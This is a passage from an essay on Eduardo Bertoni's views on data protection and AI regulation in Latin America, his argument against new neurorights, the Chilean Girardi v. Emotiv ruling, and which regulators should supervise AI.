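Derechos Digitales argues that Latin American countries adopted data protection laws because of trade. Under the EU's 1995 directive, they had to show adequate protection or risk obstacles to commerce, so they followed the European model. A law passed for that reason can win EU approval and still do little for people at home. The group's example is Argentina, the first country in the region to win an adequacy decision. The group described its rules as outdated and saw a significant deterioration in the system as a whole. In February 2022, when the group wrote this, the regulator had no permanent head.

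Carrillo and Jackson (2022), in *Follow the Leader?*, give a less bleak account of the copying itself. Of the 20 countries they studied, 12 had debated or passed data protection legislation since the EU adopted the GDPR in 2016. These countries usually took only some of its innovations, in general terms, and left the details to later regulation. That can be a sensible way to adapt a foreign law, but it leaves even more to the regulators, who are the weak point in the Derechos Digitales account.

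Bertoni came closest to replying after he left the AAIP. In *Increasing Trust In Our Digital Societies And Economies*, a post for the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a think tank at an American law firm, Bertoni (2021) concedes that the existing rules do not earn people's trust. He thinks this is because data move between countries all the time, while a regulator's powers mostly stop at the border, so a company punished in one country may escape by disputing the jurisdiction or the applicable law. He wants states, companies, academics and users to negotiate an international treaty with clear rules that authorities could ideally enforce anywhere.

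A treaty is a good answer for a regulator in Buenos Aires facing a company in California, but it does nothing about a local bank that ignores a request for an explanation because the fine is trivial. Bertoni acknowledges in passing that few countries have an independent data protection authority, but he doesn't say how a treaty would produce more of them or who would enforce the treaty.

### Still the law of 2000

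Later governments and legislators have kept trying to replace Law 25.326. AAIP drew on the 2018 text when it prepared its *Proyecto de Ley de Datos Personales*, and the government sent Congress a new bill with Poder Ejecutivo Nacional's *Mensaje* (2023). Legislators were still proposing a full replacement in Cámara de Diputados de la Nación's *Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2025). Law 25.326 was in force at that point, though that may have changed by December 2026.

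One newer proposal in the Cámara de Diputados de la Nación would apply expressly to AI systems that process personal data for decisions about people. Another, the chamber's *Transparencia Algorítmica* (2025), would keep Law 25.326 and add audits of automated systems and a right to an explanation. Bertoni created that right by resolution. If it were in a statute, a bank could no longer argue that the agency had invented it.

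## How does he think AI and other new technologies should be regulated?

Bertoni thinks courts and regulators should apply existing human rights to a new technology before anyone creates new rights for it. He accepts that the technology may still need rules of its own. He made this argument most clearly in two 2024 columns about devices that read brain activity. The most detailed text on AI with any link to him is a collective one, which the region's data protection authorities approved while he ran Argentina's authority.

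### What the authorities asked of AI developers

The Ibero-American Data Protection Network is a forum of data protection authorities from Latin America, Spain and Portugal. On 21 June 2019, at a meeting in Naucalpan, Mexico, its members approved two documents on AI. One contains ten general recommendations, which the legal news service JD Supra summarizes in a line each. They include complying with local data law, assessing the impact on people's data and building in privacy from the start. The other document, *Orientaciones Específicas para el Cumplimiento de los Principios y Derechos* (2019), contains the details.

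The detailed guidance does not name its drafters or mention Bertoni or the AAIP. As a member of the network, the AAIP shares responsibility for the two texts, but that doesn't make Bertoni their author. The texts are weaker evidence of his views than his own writing, because they show what he could presumably accept.

If the bank in Córdoba had followed the guidance when it built its loan software, it would have started with an impact assessment, which the network recommends for any AI project that uses personal data. It would have collected as little data as possible, partly to protect privacy and partly because irrelevant details can lead an algorithm to coincidental correlations. It would also have recorded how it selected the data, how it developed the algorithm and whether it tested the system before using it. Keeping these records is probably the most useful recommendation in the document,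 because an inspector would have little to examine without them.

The applicant would have known from the start that software would assess her. After refusing her, the bank would have told her roughly how the model works and, if possible, which variables it uses and how much weight each carries, though it would not have had to show her the algorithm.

She would also have had safeguards missing from the bill that the government sent to Congress in 2018. The guidance applies standards that the network adopted in 2017 as a model for national laws. These standards make the same exceptions as the bill, but if the bank relies on a contract or on consent, she can still have a human intervene, get an explanation, give her side and contest the decision.

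The standards also help with her neighbourhood. They prohibit automated processing that has the effect of discriminating by ethnic origin, so she would not have to prove that the bank meant to disadvantage Bolivian families. The network wants developers to monitor their models for bias and produce statistics on the results. But a bank can't easily check for ethnic bias without knowing its applicants' origins, and under the same guidance it should collect as little sensitive data as it can.

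The network also addressed the problem of a bank and a credit bureau blaming each other. A contractor that is free to decide which data to obtain and how to analyse them becomes legally responsible for the processing. A bureau that designs its own scoring model would therefore find it hard to claim that it was only following the bank's instructions.

All of this is advice, and some of it is undemanding. The network accepts tacit consent where national law does, meaning that a person who has seen a privacy notice and not objected counts as having agreed. It also wants explanations that don't spoil the user's experience, which gives any company an excuse to keep them short. The guidance has also aged, because its preference for quality over quantity of data suits a credit model with twenty variables but is difficult to apply to a chatbot trained on a large part of the public internet.

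### His argument against neurorights

Neurotechnology means devices that record or alter the activity of the nervous system. Some scientists and lawyers want new human rights, called neurorights, to protect people from its misuse. Bertoni argued against them in the Mexican newspaper El Universal in January 2024. In the English version, published that August as *Do we have rights that protect us from the use of Neuro-technologies?*, Bertoni (2024) argued that people already have rights that protect them.

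He begins with Joe 90, a children's television series from the late 1960s in which a machine gave a boy spy the skills of experts through electrodes on his head. Bertoni wanted that machine as a child and thinks it is now becoming real. He says people already have legal protection through four existing rights. The right to privacy covers the information that brain activity produces. The right to personal identity and self-determination matters if a device can change who someone is, and the right to equality matters if only some people can afford to enhance their brains. The fourth is the right to form and keep one's own opinions.

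The last of these is his best example. Article 19.1 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 treaty, protects people from interference with their opinions. In *Neurotecnología y derechos humanos*, slides for a 2023 panel, Bertoni (2023) quoted David Kaye, who wrote in 2018, as the UN's rapporteur on free expression, that forced neurological interventions violate that article. Kaye was applying an old right to a new technology by ordinary interpretation. Bertoni's equality example is much weaker, because a guarantee of equality before the law does not obviously entitle anyone to a device that a richer neighbour has bought.

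He also relies on a declaration of principles that the Inter-American Juridical Committee, the OAS's legal advisory body, approved in March 2023. Its third principle classes neural data as personal data, so he concludes that all the rules on personal data should apply to neural data. The full wording, which he had put on his slides, is stronger than the summary in his column. It describes neural data as "highly sensitive" and requires reinforced security and limits on decoding techniques that could identify a person. The principle therefore supports his main point that data protection law already applies, but it also implies that ordinary data protection is not quite enough.

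Sánchez, Colombara and Monti (2024), in *En defensa de los neuroderechos*, thank Bertoni as one of the experts who gave the Committee input on that declaration, along with Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University and the best-known advocate of neurorights. It is unclear how much either of them shaped the text, but in his column Bertoni presents the declaration as independent support and does not mention his input.

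The same book, a collection of commentaries by forty experts, includes a longer version of his column that criticizes the word "neurorights" more sharply. He writes that if technology that affects neurons calls for neurorights, people might as well speak of "cardiorights" or "hepatorights". He draws on the philosopher J. L. Austin's idea that words can perform actions, and argues that calling a right new pushes legislators to create it. Creating it suggests that the protection was missing, which he says weakens the rights people already have. His objection to the label seems to have hardened quickly, because one of his 2023 slides has the heading "Neurosciences and Neurorights".

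Yuste's contribution to the collection has a good reply to the joke about cardiorights. He argues that the brain is not just another organ, because thoughts, memories and emotions all come from it. A heart monitor can reveal an illness, but nobody expects it to reveal an opinion. This answers the joke but not the argument, since privacy and freedom of opinion exist to protect what goes on in people's minds.

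### Girardi v. Emotiv

Bertoni's main evidence is a case from Chile. Emotiv, a San Francisco company, sells a headband called Insight, whose sensors record the brain's electrical activity. It derives information about the wearer's gestures, preferences, reaction times and mental activity from these signals. Guido Girardi, a former senator, bought one on the company's website and received it in March 2022. He opened an account, accepted the terms and recorded his brain activity. Because he had the free licence, he could not export the recordings, which stayed in Emotiv's cloud.

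Girardi sued to protect his constitutional rights. He complained that his brain data were exposed to hacking, resale and surveillance, and that Emotiv kept the data for research even after users closed their accounts. He wanted the company to delete his data, rewrite its privacy policy for Chilean users and stop selling the headband in Chile until it had done so. Emotiv replied that he had expressly consented, that the risks he listed were hypothetical and that he had never asked it to delete anything. It also argued that the research data were anonymous and so fell outside Chile's data protection law.

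The Supreme Court ruled for Girardi on 9 August 2023. It ordered Emotiv to delete his data and told the public health institute and the customs authority to examine the device and make sure its sale and data handling complied with the law. Girardi had asked for a new privacy policy and a suspension of sales, but the court ordered neither.

Bertoni points out that the judges cited international instruments as well as Chilean law, and he lists five: the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, and three UNESCO declarations, on science, the human genome and bioethics. The list is less impressive than it looks, because only the Covenant is a binding treaty. The judges mentioned the Universal Declaration and the genome declaration only because a passage they quoted from the declaration on science names both. They cited the Covenant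 for everyone's right to enjoy the benefits of scientific progress, which is an odd basis for restricting a device. They did not cite the American Convention, or the treaty article on opinions that Bertoni considers so important.

### How much did the new amendment matter?

Chile had amended its constitution in 2021, two years before the ruling. The amendment requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. It also requires legislators to regulate the use of technology on people and to give special protection to "brain activity, as well as the information that comes from it". Girardi had led the push for the amendment in the Senate, so his case was in effect a test of his own reform. That makes it an awkward example for Bertoni, who thinks such reforms are unnecessary.

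The judges quoted the amendment before any other rule and discussed why legislators had proposed it. They then called it a "direct mandate of protection" in the same sentence that introduces the international instruments. Bertoni quotes only the second half of that sentence. His column says that the Court also cited Chilean law, but does not mention that this law included a recent provision about the brain.

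Still, much of the decision could have stood without the amendment. The Court rejected Emotiv's defence about anonymous data using a 2006 law on scientific research on human beings, which requires prior, express and informed consent. The judges held that customers who accept a product's terms have not agreed to take part in research. They found violations of the constitutional guarantees of physical and mental integrity and of private life. Both guarantees predate the 2021 amendment, although it is part of the article on integrity. The judges also noted that the headband lacked a customs certificate, an issue unrelated to neurorights.

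The amendment probably mattered most for the other half of the order. The health institute had told the courts that Insight did not need its authorisation. The Supreme Court nevertheless held that the authorities must examine such a device before anyone may sell it in Chile, because it reaches into something that used to be entirely private. That requirement follows fairly easily from a constitutional instruction to protect brain activity, but is difficult to derive from the older health rules. The case therefore supports Bertoni's position on deleting data much more than his position on controlling products.

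The amendment may also not have created a new right at all. It does not use the word neurorights, and it mostly requires Congress to pass a law. Bertoni does not object to such a law. In the longer version of his column, he notes that nuclear technology is highly regulated and accepts that devices affecting the brain may need regulation too. He wants legislators to treat implants differently from headbands, devices that alter neural activity differently from those that only record it, and the brain differently from the peripheral nerves. These distinctions are sensible for medical safety but less useful for privacy, since Insight, an external device that only records, was still intrusive enough to worry a supreme court.

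### The case for new rights

Advocates of neurorights usually start from four rights proposed by the scholars Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno: cognitive liberty, mental privacy, mental integrity and psychological continuity. Three of the four resemble rights on Bertoni's list, and article 5 of the American Convention already protects mental integrity. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether the existing wording is enough than about what deserves protection.

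Yuste's best evidence that existing privacy rights are not enough is his foundation's study of the contracts that neurotechnology companies offer their customers. It found that the companies take ownership of all the neural data and that most allow themselves to sell it to others, even though privacy rights were already in force. Bertoni could answer that this is a failure of enforcement, and that renaming an unenforced right does not improve it. But a specific text can make enforcement easier. A judge who has to stretch a general privacy clause may hesitate, whereas the Chilean judges had a sentence about brain activity to refer to.

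Several academics share Bertoni's worry. Diego Borbón, a Colombian researcher, reviews their arguments in the collection by Sánchez and colleagues. Christoph Bublitz fears that multiplying rights would devalue the existing ones. Joseph Fins thinks the Chilean reform is premature and could obstruct research into treatments for people with disorders of consciousness. The article *Reflexiones sobre el potencial de protección internacional de los derechos humanos* examines the existing rights most likely to help and concludes that their protection is not clearly insufficient, worldwide or regionally.

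Borbón prefers narrow laws to sweeping ones. He cites a bill introduced in Argentina's Congress in 2022 that would require a person's informed consent and a court order before anyone could use neurotechnology on them in criminal proceedings. A defendant could rely on such a rule without a debate about cognitive liberty. The bill also fits Bertoni's position well, because it protects the established rights to privacy and a fair trial by regulating one use of a technology.

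Another option is a charter that collects people's digital rights in one document. Spain adopted one in 2021 with a section on neurotechnologies, but it is not binding and only guides public policy. Because courts don't have to apply such a charter, it creates little risk of rights inflation, but it would also have been of little use to Girardi. The Ibero-American states also have a charter of digital principles and rights. To put it into practice, Remolina Angarita (2026), in *Actualización de los estándares de protección de datos de la Red Iberoamericana*, proposes updating the Ibero-American network's 2017 data protection standards to cover AI, neurotechnology and the protection of children, and attaches a model law on neurotechnology. This would put the new protections into data protection rules, where Bertoni's argument suggests they belong.

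### From headbands to AI

Bertoni's columns are about the brain and do not apply the argument to AI in general. The announcements of two recent appearances do not report what he said. In May 2025 he attended a workshop in Berlin with members of the UN Human Rights Council's advisory committee, who were preparing guidelines on neurotechnology. American University Washington College of Law's *Bertoni Joins Experts in Berlin to Inform UN Human Rights Guidelines* (2025) quotes the Council's request for guidelines on "applying the existing human rights framework", which is close to his own formula. He also joined a panel for Mexican legislators on AI and data rules under the USMCA, the trade agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada. In American University Washington College of Law's notice of the event, *Artificial Intelligence, Data Governance, and Regulatory Harmonization under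 the USMCA*, the centre he directs stresses the need to bring human rights into technology policy.

The argument can be extended to AI, at least where the state makes the decision, though this extension is not Bertoni's. Suppose a ministry uses software to reject the Córdoba woman's application for a subsidised loan. She can challenge the decision using existing rights, without a new right to AI transparency. Under the American Convention she can demand reasons, as she could from any state agency, and "The system ranked you too low" is hardly a reason. Under the right of access to public information, she or a journalist can request the contract with the software company and any test results, which may provide evidence for a discrimination claim.

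But suppose the ministry never tested the software, kept no records and bought a model that even its developer can't explain. Her right to information then gets her nothing, because there are no records to disclose. A court might rightly hold that a state may not decide people's cases with such a system, but the ruling would come years after the refusal. Somebody has to require the tests and records in advance. The network's 2019 guidance recommends both, and a statute could make them compulsory. Bertoni's concession about regulation matters so much because existing rights can establish what the state owes her, but she may never be able to prove a violation without technical rules.

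### Who should supervise AI?

If neural data are personal data, as Bertoni argues, a data protection authority can already investigate a company like Emotiv. It can also investigate any AI system that scores or identifies people. His columns do not discuss whether such authorities should supervise AI as a whole, which is still debated across the region.

In August 2024, Colombia's data protection authority, the SIC, issued a circular on the use of personal data to develop, deploy or use AI systems, reasoning that most of these systems need large amounts of data, usually including personal data. According to *Personal Data Protection Framework in Relation to AI*, a summary by the law firm OlarteMoure, the SIC later studied whether Colombia's data protection law was sufficient for AI and recommended updates. Bertoni recommends roughly the same order for rights, with countries applying existing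 law first and then changing what doesn't work.

The practical case for these authorities is good. They already have staff who know how to investigate a database, and the AAIP has the power to demand a company's software. A new AI agency would investigate many of the same companies over the same systems, and the two regulators could easily contradict each other.

The argument against relying on data protection authorities is that AI raises problems beyond personal data. An AI system that misjudges the load on a bridge or helps someone design a toxin may involve no personal data at all, and a privacy lawyer is not the obvious person to check it. Even the Emotiv case went to the health and customs authorities, partly because Chile had no data protection authority in 2023. Existing regulators for medicine, banking or transport could supervise AI in their own fields, with the data protection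 authority responsible for personal data in all of them. General-purpose models don't belong to any one field, so a specialised body might be the best way to cover them. It would need the autonomy that Argentina's data regulator lacked at first.
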